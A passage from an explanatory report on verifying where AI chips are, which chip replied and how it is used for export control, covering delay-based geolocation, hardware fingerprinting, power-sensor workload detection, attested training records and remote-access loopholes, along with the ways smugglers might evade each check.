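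This is a relay, and the defence is to time the signed reply itself. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the round trip takes at least 25 ms. The landmark's cut-off for ruling out Hainan is 19 ms, so the chip fails the test. Routing the reply through the Malaysian server can only add to the delay.

Unfortunately, the clock now also measures how long the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 40 ms, even a chip next door to the landmark will miss the 19 ms cut-off. The verifier has to subtract an allowance *p* for the chip's work, so that the formula becomes:

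*d* ≤ 100 × (*t* − *p*) km

If the signing allowance is too long, the relay works again. Suppose the verifier allows 50 ms to accommodate slower servers, but the chip in Shenzhen needs only 40. Its reply arrives after about 65 ms. The verifier subtracts 50, gets 15, and concludes that the chip can't be in China. Each spare millisecond in the allowance lets the smuggler hide 100 km of distance.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, raise the same problem for a different kind of reply, which identifies the chip by small manufacturing quirks instead of a key. Their test takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by only 1% from run to run, the uncertainty would be 29 ms, or 2,900 km. An owner might also gain time by running the chip faster than its normal speed. A signature should take far less than 2.9 seconds, but neither IAPS nor the unsigned follow-up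 gives a measured signing time for any Nvidia chip. Without knowing the signing time and how much it varies, it is hard to tell how close to a border the method could work.

The distance-bounding protocols that Stefan Brands and David Chaum presented in 1993 keep the signature out of the timed part of the exchange. The device first picks a string of secret random bits and sends the verifier a sealed version, so that it can't change them later. The verifier then sends random bits one at a time, and the device immediately answers each by combining it with the next secret bit, which takes almost no calculation. The device reveals its secret bits and signs the whole exchange only after the last answer. A relay can't answer early, because it doesn't know the secret bits.

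To use this on an AI chip, the maker would have to let the chip answer single bits with very little delay. The CPU and network card would still sit between the chip and the landmark. The unsigned follow-up says only that the CPU must not be able to copy the chip's credentials or use them remotely. It suggests that newer products, which put the CPU and the AI chip close together, would narrow the gap. That works only if the CPU can prove that the AI chip it is connected to is the one on the same board.

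All of this assumes that nobody has copied the device key into another machine, because that machine could be placed beside the landmark and sign replies quickly even if the chip were far away.

### The tests so far

The most detailed public measurements come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented chips from cloud companies and checked whether the chips were where the companies said they were. They used the same formula and the same speed of about 200 km per millisecond, but used public landmarks instead of building their own.

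Alpay and Alpay first tested location on a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia, Bulgaria. They sent ordinary pings between it and 48 measuring stations at known places, and 30 gave a usable result. Networks treat such pings as low priority, and the replies were slow. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. They then checked 11 cities against all the circles, which ruled out nine, including New York, Mumbai and Tokyo. That left Sofia and Reykjavik, which is about 3,700 km from Sofia. (The paper counts all 11 cities as decoys, but its table includes Sofia, so the fairer score is nine of ten decoys ruled out.) The researchers chose Sofia because the machine's network records pointed to a Bulgarian telecoms company, but an owner can fake such records with a rented machine.

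For a rented B200, the researchers used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices worldwide. The server ignored pings, so the devices timed attempts to connect to one of its open ports, the numbered channels on which a server accepts connections. Of the 169 devices that got a response, one reported a time of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered location, so that location was presumably wrong. The researchers discarded this device, and measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, which meant the server was within 79 km of it. All 11 decoy cities failed the location check.

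A third test used 167 devices and an older Nvidia chip, the V100. It placed the chip within 270 km of its claimed site and also rejected all 11 decoys. The result differed from the B200's largely because the nearest usable landmark's circle was 298 km instead of 79 km. In all three tests, accuracy followed the distance to the closest landmark, as the formula predicts.

These are good results for a method that costs almost nothing and needs no help from Nvidia, but they are weaker as evidence about smuggling. The decoys were only names on a list, and nobody moved a chip or tried to disguise its location. Many of the decoys in the Sofia test were thousands of kilometres away, whereas a Vietnamese data centre and a Chinese one might be an hour's drive apart.

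More importantly, the devices timed the server's open port, not the chip. Alpay and Alpay identified the chip separately, from a pattern in its memory timings. A substitute chip would produce a different pattern, which they argue prevents a relay. But the timed connection didn't contain the pattern, so a server in the right city could have accepted the connection while a chip elsewhere produced the correct pattern. The researchers put both results into one hashed record, which stops anyone from editing them later but doesn't establish that they came from the same place.

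A test that timed a chip's own signature would answer this objection. Avellar mentions a "rudimentary" prototype on Nvidia's H100, and Transformer describes a successful demonstration on H100s that used Google Cloud servers as landmarks. CAIS Action Fund also refers to working H100 prototypes. But none of these sources reports how many chips the developers tested, how far away the landmarks were, or how often the system was wrong. The demonstrations are evidence that the pieces can work together, but they don't yet show how well the system would work in northern Vietnam.

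According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, Nvidia's own monitoring software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official made only the modest claim that its accuracy is comparable to that of other internet-based services.

Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, has proposed a tougher trial in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. A government-funded institute would attack Lucid's system with methods that Lucid had not reviewed in advance, including forged attestations and hidden network routes. To pass, the system would have to detect an unauthorised move of the chips. Both sides would also commit to publishing failures. This kind of trial would be more useful than adding another hundred decoy cities, because a smuggler is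 unlikely to be as cooperative as the cloud companies in the Sofia and B200 tests.

### What the landmarks would cost

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed several dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500–3,000 to install and $2,000–6,500 a year to run, and called these unit costs extremely tentative. Three dozen landmarks at the top of both ranges would cost about $810,000 over three years, which is consistent with the overall estimate.

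Later estimates are much higher. Transformer reported in 2025 that IAPS now expected 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar gives the same range for the landmarks, plus less than $1 million for the firmware, and attributes both to the 2024 report, but that report doesn't contain the higher figure. The increase comes partly from the larger number of landmarks and partly from a price per server about four times the highest IAPS first assumed.

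Renting capacity from cloud companies, as the H100 demonstration did, could bring the price down again. But some cloud companies carry traffic over private networks that add delay, so the unsigned follow-up recommends data centres with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers instead. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives a small example from British Columbia in September 2024. Delays to Microsoft's cloud were so long that the formula's distance limit reached across the Pacific, while Amazon's cloud responded several times faster. A cheap landmark with a slow connection would fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are, and someone would have to spend time on each of them.

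Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million per year, is small compared with the value of the chips. Spread over a million chips, it comes to $12.50 per chip per year. CNAS estimated that mailing in a single chip would cost about $200, before fixed costs.

Estimates of how soon a system could be ready differ more widely. Transformer cites an IAPS figure of as little as six months, and Avellar lists the method among those that could be in place in about a year. Scher and Thiergart give two to four years. Part of the disagreement may be about how determined an opponent the system must withstand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the software version as feasible in the near term, but says hardware with strong protection against tampering still needs research and development.

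## Can a chip be recognised without trusting its stored key?

The location checks described so far work only if the device key stays inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn that a smuggler with the right laboratory equipment might extract the key, because Nvidia did not design confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks.

Other chips have no key that an inspector can use. Nvidia's older V100 and its gaming cards don't offer attestation to renters, and H100s offer it only in confidential-computing mode. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that chips with weak security features may need replacing, which would be slow and expensive. A test that runs as ordinary software on existing chips would avoid the need to replace them.

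A *hardware fingerprint* is a pattern in a chip's behaviour that results from tiny differences in manufacturing. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that these differences affect how fast a chip can run and how much current it leaks, so chips of the same model perform slightly differently. A program can measure the pattern whenever an inspector asks, so the chip doesn't have to store a secret.

*Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025) traces the idea to two papers from 2002. In one, Pappu and colleagues identified a token full of randomly placed particles by the speckle pattern it produced when they shone a laser through it. In the other, Gassend and colleagues identified silicon chips by their manufacturing differences. Engineers call such an object a *physically unclonable function*, or PUF. Its response to each challenge depends on its physical structure, and in theory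 nobody can build a second object that responds identically.

According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), a good fingerprint is unique enough that two devices rarely share one, and stable enough that neither time nor deliberate interference changes it. Some patterns are stable but shared by every chip of the same model. For example, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding errors in a chip's arithmetic, which can show that an H100 is being passed off as another model but can't distinguish one H100 from another.

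### Enrolment and comparison

Tee and Happel propose that the maker or a regulator enrol each chip before sale. The chip runs a fingerprinting program many times, each time with a different random number, or *seed*, that changes the result. The verifier keeps the seeds and results. After the sale, the verifier sends the chip one of these seeds, the chip reruns the program, and the verifier compares the new result with the enrolled one. The verifier never reuses a seed, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

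Suppose chip A-17 has four small processors that race to add one to a shared counter, and each records the number it finds there. At enrolment, with seed 64, they record 2, 0, 3 and 1. Another chip, B-04, gives 0, 3, 1 and 2 with the same seed. A year later, the verifier sends seed 64 to a chip that is supposed to be A-17 and gets 2, 1, 3 and 0.

The verifier adds up the differences between the new numbers and each enrolled record. The total is 2 for A-17 and 8 for B-04, so the reply probably came from A-17. The match isn't exact because two of the processors finished in a different order this time. The verifier therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept, which it wouldn't have to do with a signature, since a signature is either valid or invalid.

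The verifier's records also need more protection than a list of public keys would. Having a chip's public key doesn't let anyone sign as that chip, but someone who stole the enrolled fingerprints would have the answers to all future challenges.

Enrolment could also take hours per chip. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds. Tee and Happel enrolled eight runs per seed, at about 2.9 seconds a run. At that rate, enrolling each chip would take 1.7 hours for weekly checks and nearly 12 hours for daily ones.

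### The race to a counter

Tee and Happel's program is a larger version of this race. The basic method comes from *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025), which studied how websites could track visitors. An H200 has 132 processors, each of which can run many threads, or sequences of instructions. In each round, the seed determines which thread a processor enters in the race and how long that thread waits before starting. The program runs many rounds and combines the counter values into one fingerprint.

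The researchers rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. They treated eight of the ten runs as enrolment and the other two as later checks, and repeated the analysis with different splits. Matching each check to the closest enrolled fingerprint among all 24 chips identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Guessing would have succeeded about 4% of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

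The result is promising for a program that needs no changes to the chip. In a further test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds also produced clearly different fingerprints, which the defence against replay requires.

However, the right chip was always among the 24 candidates. A smuggler might substitute a chip that nobody has enrolled, and a search for the closest match would still return an enrolled chip. To reject the substitute, the verifier needs a limit on how much a chip's fingerprint may differ from the enrolled one. Fingerprints from the same H200 occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would reject some genuine chips and a loose one might accept substitutes. Tee and Happel don't report how often either error would happen.

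Even a small error rate would produce many false alarms in a large fleet. If checks failed for 1.5% of genuine chips, the upper limit of the interval for two runs, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 false alarms. BIS completed only 1,840 end-use checks of all kinds in fiscal 2025. Repeating the test would clear many of these alarms if the errors were random, but not if certain chips had unstable fingerprints.

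### Maps of memory delay

Alpay and Alpay measured how long a chip's processors take to read its memory. Processors farther from a given part of the memory take longer to read it. Their program has one processor at a time read from memory and counts the clock cycles until the data arrives, which produces a map of delays across the chip.

They ran an RTX 5090, a gaming card, at full load for six hours and recorded a map about once a minute. The typical delay for a given processor varied by only 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average. Each of the 358 maps had a correlation of more than 0.9997 with the first, where 1 means an identical pattern.

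The maps also reveal a chip's generation. On a V100, the memory behaved as a single unit. On an H200, it behaved as two halves, and a request that crossed between them took 31 cycles longer. A B200 is made of two joined pieces of silicon, and crossing the join took 30 extra cycles. An inspector could use this to check whether a supposed H200 was actually a B200, which matters because the export rules treat chip models differently.

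The paper's evidence for recognising an individual chip is much weaker. Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, and their program assigned every processor's measurements to the correct card. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 processors, so counting the processors could have told them apart. The experiment doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier work for that claim.

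In a companion paper, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) come closer to recognising a chip without trusting its stored key. They measured two L40s, a data-centre model. The chips' average delays differed by only 0.28 cycles out of about 278, but their latency maps had a correlation of just 0.63, and a classifier told them apart every time. However, the two machines used different driver versions, and two chips are too few to show how often a pair might look alike.

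Part of the difference may also come from which processors Nvidia switches off. The L40's design has 144 processors, two of which are disabled in each chip, and Alpay and Başaran think the choice of these two contributes to the pattern. There are only 10,296 possible pairs, so if that choice explained the whole pattern, a million L40s would average about 97 chips per pattern. Manufacturing variation would have to distinguish chips with the same pair disabled, and a test of two chips can't show whether it does.

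The best evidence that the pattern belongs to the chip itself comes from older and smaller processors. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) timed graphics tasks in a web browser and could tell which of ten computers with the same Nvidia graphics card they were timing 95.8% of the time. When they swapped the processors of two otherwise identical Intel computers, the patterns moved with the processors, whereas swapping the hard drives had made no difference.

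### The cost of 2.9 seconds

When the chip's work takes 2.9 seconds, even a small error in the time the verifier allows for it matters. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur needs 2,900 ms to produce its fingerprint, and the verifier allows exactly that. The owner moves the chip to Shenzhen, which adds at least 25 ms to the round trip, but cuts the program's running time by 1%, which saves 29 ms. The reply can then arrive after 2,896 ms, earlier than the verifier would expect from a chip beside the landmark. The owner can add a short delay so that the reply doesn't look suspiciously early.

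A 1% time saving can hide up to 2,900 km, and a 7% saving about 20,000 km, enough to reach the other side of the Earth. An owner might save time by running the chip above its normal speed or, as Tee and Happel point out, by making the program more efficient.

To limit the error to 100 km, the verifier would have to predict the running time to within 1 ms, about one part in 2,900. Using the same predicted time for all H200s would not be accurate enough, because chips of the same model run at slightly different speeds. The verifier could time each chip at enrolment, but the owner could speed the chip up later. Tee and Happel don't report how much the running time varied between runs.

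A shorter test would help. Laor and colleagues built a prototype in which a processor's threads raced for access to a shared lock. The test took 150 ms and identified Intel processors with 98% accuracy. Saving 1% of that time would gain 1.5 ms, which corresponds to 150 km. That would be tolerable in Kuala Lumpur but not near Hanoi. Nobody has shown that a race this short can identify data-centre chips reliably.

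Brands and Chaum's protocol avoids a similar problem by leaving the slow signature until after the timed exchange. That wouldn't work here, because a fingerprint can't be used to sign the record of the exchange. Without a signature, a computer in Malaysia could give the fast answers and a chip in Shenzhen could supply the fingerprint afterwards.

### Restarts, heat and age

A chip enrolled at the factory will be switched off, shipped and restarted before its first check. Laor and colleagues trained their identification system on ten Intel computers, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 50.3% after the computers were restarted. Some computers kept the same fingerprint, while others had fingerprints that changed considerably with each restart. A browser update also reduced accuracy from around 90% to 60%, so an update to a chip's driver might cause similar problems.

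The newer tests don't settle whether data-centre chips are more stable. Tee and Happel leave the effects of transport, power cycling and temperature to future research. Alpay and Başaran found that the average delay for each processor stayed almost constant during an hour at full load. But when they trained a program to recognise an L40's individual processors from detailed measurements of the idle chip, it was right only 8.5% of the time when the chip was busy. After retraining on a busy chip, it was right 91.4% of the time. A verifier might therefore have to enrol each chip under several workloads.

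Laor and colleagues found no effect from temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C, well below the 62 °C that Alpay and Alpay's card reached under load. Laor and colleagues' longest controlled test lasted 24 days, during which accuracy fell slightly in one of the two browsers. Data-centre chips stay in use for years, and none of these experiments shows whether a fingerprint lasts that long.

### Copying the behaviour

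An adversary who can't copy a key might copy the fingerprint instead. This looks easy with a memory map, because the map hardly changes. The owner could measure the chip once, save the map and send it from a computer in another country. Alpay and Alpay argue that a substitute machine wouldn't reproduce the enrolled map, but that holds only if the machine runs the test. They claim the method works for hosts that cooperate, and a smuggler would not cooperate.

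Asking for a random part of the map each time wouldn't solve this. Alpay and Başaran made 36,352 measurements on one L40, one for each pairing of a processor with a place in memory. A formula with about 800 numbers reproduced 98% of the variation. Even without the formula, all the measurements would fit easily on an ordinary computer.

The counter race should be harder to imitate, because each seed changes the delays and the threads that compete. But Tee and Happel developed it by trial and error, without detailed knowledge of how the chip works inside, so they can't rule out a fast simulation. An imitator would also have nearly three seconds to calculate an answer. Tee and Happel recommend repeated attempts to break the method, and a large collection of different fingerprinting programs, some of them kept secret until use. The secret programs would still have to run on every chip at enrolment,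 so that the verifier has answers to compare against later.

### Chips already sold

The same problem applies to chips that left the factory without enrolment. Their owners could run the program now, but an owner who has already diverted a chip could enrol a substitute under its name. A chip with a working device key, which V100s and gaming cards lack, could prevent this by signing its first fingerprint, provided nobody had copied the key by then.

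An official could instead enrol a chip in person, either during a site visit or when an owner sends it in for inspection. For the mail-in checks that CNAS proposed, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and embassy staff who can spot replicas and swapped serial numbers. If the staff installed the chip in their own test machine, they could enrol it and recognise it later even if its label had changed. They would know where the chip was and control the computer around it, so neither the 2.9 seconds nor a saved copy of the fingerprint would help a smuggler. But the fingerprint would still have to stay the same after the journey and the restart.

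## What can attestation show about how a chip is used?

An inspector who has established that chip A-17 is in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur doesn't yet know what the chip is being used for. The operator might make any of four claims about its use, and some are much easier to prove than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip runs approved firmware | Signed attestation report | The chip, checked against its maker's reference values |
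| The chip is busy | Readings of power, temperature and activity | The operator's software, or a sensor that an inspector owns |
| The chip runs a particular program | Signed measurements of the program and the chip together | The server's processor and the AI chip |
| The chip serves a permitted user for a permitted purpose | Identity documents, contracts, billing records | The operator and its customer |

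Ordinary attestation covers only the firmware and settings. The customer's program enters the chip's memory later, as data, and another customer's program may replace it after an hour. Nvidia can publish reference values for its own firmware, but it has no list of correct measurements for its customers' programs. A-17 would send the same report whether it was forecasting the weather, training a language model or sitting idle.

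### Signs of activity

Nvidia's chips report their power draw, temperature, clock speed and data transfers through a software library called NVML. These readings are called *telemetry*. A chip that draws full power for weeks is probably running a large job, and the pattern of readings can also suggest what kind of job it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that used power, network and processor activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

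Those operators were not trying to hide anything. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 20 ways of disguising training from a detector that used NVML readings. The detector averaged 98.2% accuracy but caught only 42.6% of cases with the most effective disguise. In that disguise, the operator mixed long stretches of *inference*, the running of a finished model, with short bursts of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of weights (the adjustable numbers in a model) instead of all of them.

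An operator could alter the readings instead of disguising the job, just as it could alter a serial number that its own software reports. For example, it could record the telemetry from a lawful job and replay it while a hidden job runs. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would catch this, because it would receive genuine readings from the wrong job. The chip would have to sign fresh readings itself, or the inspector would need a separate instrument.

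Gargiulo and Kulp used a separate instrument, a current sensor clamped around the power cables of an H200, which took ten million readings a second. In a training step, the chip runs data through the model, calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and then updates the weights. Inference does not update the weights. During an update, the chip mostly waits for its memory, which causes a brief dip in power that the sensor can detect.

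The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training runs in four ways, which slowed them by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it on the other three, and it detected at least 99% of the disguised training in three cases. In the fourth, LoRA mixed with inference, it detected 48–88%, and adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98%.

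That is a strong result against someone who is trying to cheat, but it comes from a single chip and fairly small models. The researchers also made sure every training recording contained a complete weight update. A large training run might go longer than five seconds between updates, so an inspector would probably need longer recordings. Someone would also have to install the sensor inside the server and make sure nobody tampered with it, which would remove much of the saving over a site visit. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the same kind of measurement to the narrower question of whether a chip is doing the job its operator declared.

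### Proof of a loaded program

Confidential computing can provide signed evidence about the program itself. The server's CPU measures the software in a confidential virtual machine when it starts, and the AI chip separately signs its usual attestation report. The virtual machine and the chip then agree on encryption keys, so nothing else on the server can read or change the data passing between them.

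A verifier needs the CPU's report to identify the software and the AI chip's report to identify the chip that does most of the calculation. The encrypted connection links the two reports. According to Asad and Grunseid, the chip releases the connection's keys only after the attestation has passed.

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't describe what it does. If the CPU reports 588, the verifier needs another source to know that 588 is, for example, a speech-recognition program whose code an expert has read. Even identifying the program isn't enough if it is a general-purpose one that runs whatever code a customer sends it, because its measurement would be 588 regardless of what that code does.

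*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds a program's inputs and outputs to the signed report. For fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, the report contains hashes of the original model, the training data, the settings and the new model. The verifier learns that a known procedure produced the new model from the original model and the training data, without seeing either model or the data. A second report can show that the new model produced a particular answer.

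Large datasets made this harder because they often don't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, in random order, while it trains. The operator could change the disk's contents at any time, and a normal hash of the records would depend on the order in which the program read them.

PAL\*M instead hashes each record as the program reads it, multiplies the hashes together and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime number. Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. Their product is 105, so the remainder is 6, whatever order the program reads them in. If the operator replaces the second record with one whose hash is 8, the product is 168 and the remainder is 3. PAL\*M also includes each record's position in its hash, so the operator can't supply record 2 in place of record 3.

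How much attestation slows a job depends on how much other work the chip has to do. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, in 425 minutes instead of 401 when the data stayed on disk. Fine-tuning three larger models took at most about 2% longer. But a single question to Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the system had to hash the model first. Over a session of 50 questions, the same delay added only 13%. The researchers report a slowdown of under 11% for common operations, but they calculate it as a share of the total time including the delay. All these delays are in addition to the slowdown from confidential computing itself.

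The researchers used a formal verification tool to confirm that, under their protocol, an operator who controls the server's software can't forge a report. But they assumed that the CPU and the H100 work as intended, and they excluded physical attacks, such as swapping the AI chip or tapping the memory connections, so the result doesn't cover a smuggler who can open the server. Their experiments used only one AI chip. Asad and Grunseid's training tests used eight, all in one server, while the largest training runs use thousands of servers. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could prove its own share of the work, but leave the details to future research.

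Cloud companies already have some of the necessary parts. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google and Amazon rent out protected virtual machines, but neither offers this protection through its main service for running AI models. The paper estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required attested inference.

### Records of past training

An operator can use such proofs to show what a lawful job did and leave out an unlawful one. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that chips keep records whether or not the operator wants to prove anything. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, save a copy of the model weights held in its memory and store a hash of that copy. The timing would be random because an operator who knew it in advance could swap in harmless weights just before.

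An inspector would later read a hash from the chip and ask the operator for the matching weights and a *training transcript*, which would contain the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector could rerun parts of the training to see whether they led to the saved weights. Those weights contain millions of numbers, and Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could find a false training history that ended in exactly those numbers.

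Shavit presented the proposal as a list of problems to solve. Rerunning a training job doesn't reproduce it perfectly, so the inspector has to allow for small differences without accepting a false transcript. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to recognise such work, so some chips would have to be exempt. He also expected that a government with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's logging, so inspectors would still have to examine a sample of chips for damage.

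Progress since then has been slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that logging weights on chips was one to five years away and that proving transcripts was one to three years away. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed proof of training as a research problem.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that an attested program write the transcript as training proceeds. Each entry commits to the weights before and after an update, and the verifier checks that every entry starts with the weights the previous one ended with. If one entry ends with a weight hash of 52 and the next begins with a hash of 61, part of the history is missing. The verifier also compares the record with the finished model, so an operator can't attach a harmless history to a different model. This makes a declared training run harder to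 falsify, but a run on chips without the software would leave no record.

### Counting operations and chips

A meter inside each chip could reveal that an operator left a job out of its declarations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes meters that count a chip's calculations and have the chip sign the total. If the declared jobs add up to 60% of the total, the operator has to explain the other 40%.

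The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Shavit's figures, an H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one chip would need around 317 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would need around 12 days, but each chip's meter would show only a ten-thousandth of the total, so a verifier has to know which chips worked together.

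O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to control this. The maker could build chips into a fixed group, with fast connections within the group and only slow ones outside it. Or each chip could check the identity of the chips it connects to and limit their number, with a cap that a regulator could raise. A fixed group is simpler, but chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and the operator has to be able to replace them.

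An operator might get around either limit by splitting a training run between several permitted groups and tampering with only the few chips that pass combined results from one group to another. Training methods that need less communication make this easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

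Some of the hardware for these limits now exists. O'Gara and colleagues noted that the H100 could encrypt its connection to the CPU, but that fast links between chips would probably need encryption too. Blackwell chips can encrypt those links. Meters are further off. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have them.

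### A restricted customer in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company keeps A-17 in Kuala Lumpur and rents it to a firm in Singapore. The firm is a front for a Chinese company that has no licence to use such chips. Engineers in Shenzhen log in, upload their data and download a trained model a month later.

A-17 still signs with its own key and replies too quickly to be in China, so it correctly passes both the identity and location checks. A site visit would find nothing wrong either, because only data has crossed a border.

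Remote access, including rentals like this, supplies an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Much of this access was legal until the November 2026 rule. One supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

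American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted chips to China, which the company denies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended dealing with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one". A full count would be good evidence that the chips had not gone to China, but it wouldn't show who was using them.

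Telemetry would not settle that either. It would show that A-17 was busy for a month, and a current sensor might show that it was training a model, but a chip rented by a Malaysian university could produce the same readings.

The missing evidence is about the customer and has to come from people and documents. Under "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, the operator would have to find out who owns the Singaporean firm, who runs it and what it wants the chip for. The operator's billing records also show how many chip-hours each customer uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to issue warnings as a customer approaches a set limit, without looking at the customer's code. A customer could still split its work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small account.

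Attestation could add a little to these checks. A confidential program could accept commands only from the holder of a registered customer's private key, and include the matching public key in its signed report. The Malaysian operator could then no longer secretly let someone else use the chip. But the Singaporean firm could send its private key to someone in Shenzhen, and the report would look the same.

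If the customer claimed a permitted purpose, workload evidence would become more useful. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so the Singaporean firm might say that it was training one for an online shop. A report like PAL\*M's could show that an approved recommender program had used a dataset with a particular hash. Someone would still have to inspect the data, or trust a program to do so, to learn whether it contained shopping records or military documents. Ordinary confidential computing could make a false claim harder to detect, because it hides the job from the Malaysian operator, who might otherwise notice that the "recommender" was a large language model. The operator or the regulator would have to make the signed evidence a condition of the rental.

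Lawful customers would lose some privacy under these measures. Identity checks would give operators, and perhaps a foreign government, the names of a company's owners and an outline of its plans. A competitor can infer from chip-hours alone that a large new model is on the way. Training transcripts contain a developer's data and weights, so Shavit suggested checking them in a computing centre that both sides trust. Current sensors may reveal more than an inspector needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers recovered the design and weights of AI models from physical signals. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use such mechanisms to watch their own citizens.

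A regulator could limit these costs by asking all large customers for their identity and chip-hours, but only those claiming an exemption for evidence about their workload. The Singaporean firm would then have to present a convincing owner as well as a convincing program.

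## How much confidence does a valid answer deserve?

A valid answer to a challenge sent to A-17 shows that somebody used A-17's key. How confident the verifier can be that A-17 itself replied, from Kuala Lumpur and with approved firmware, depends on what the people around the chip can fake. A valid answer supports each claim against five kinds of adversary roughly as follows, provided the verifier uses a fresh nonce, checks for revoked certificates and times the signed reply.

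| Claim | Careless owner | Reseller who keeps chips offline | Operator who controls the host | Owner with a hardware laboratory | Dishonest or compromised maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine chip replied | High | No answer | High | Uncertain | Low |
| It is the same chip as before | High | No answer | High | Uncertain | Low |
| It is where it should be | High, if a landmark is close | No answer | Medium | Uncertain | Low |
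| It runs approved firmware | High | No answer | High, until the next reset | Uncertain | Low |

A careless owner isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a valid answer is almost certainly true. The errors are false alarms, such as a repaired chip that fails attestation because nobody has updated its driver. Location is the exception, because a location check may be unable to rule out a violation for a chip near Hanoi, even if its owner is honest.

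Nvidia's assumed adversary is an operator who controls the host, the server that contains the chip. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, this operator may control the server's operating system, tamper with traffic between the CPU and the AI chip, load other firmware onto the chip or unplug it. None of these actions reveals the device key, so the operator still can't make one chip pass for another.

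The firmware claim is also well supported, but only until the chip is next reset. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until then. An operator could therefore pass a check, reset the chip and load an older Nvidia-signed version with a known flaw. The next report would show the older version number, so a verifier who checks daily would notice within a day.

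The operator might also try to reuse an old report. Nvidia's attestation service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request with the same nonce for the same chip, according to Nvidia's white paper on the H100. But each server keeps its own record, so a verifier still needs to choose the nonce itself. Location gets only a medium rating because a relay can still succeed if the verifier allows too much time for signing.

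A dishonest maker could undermine all four claims. It could certify a chip that doesn't exist, keep a copy of a private key, or sign firmware that reports false measurements. Nvidia states in its white paper that it destroys every copy of the private keys during manufacture and keeps only the public ones. Outsiders can't confirm this, and Gu and colleagues found that most of the system's components are closed to inspection.

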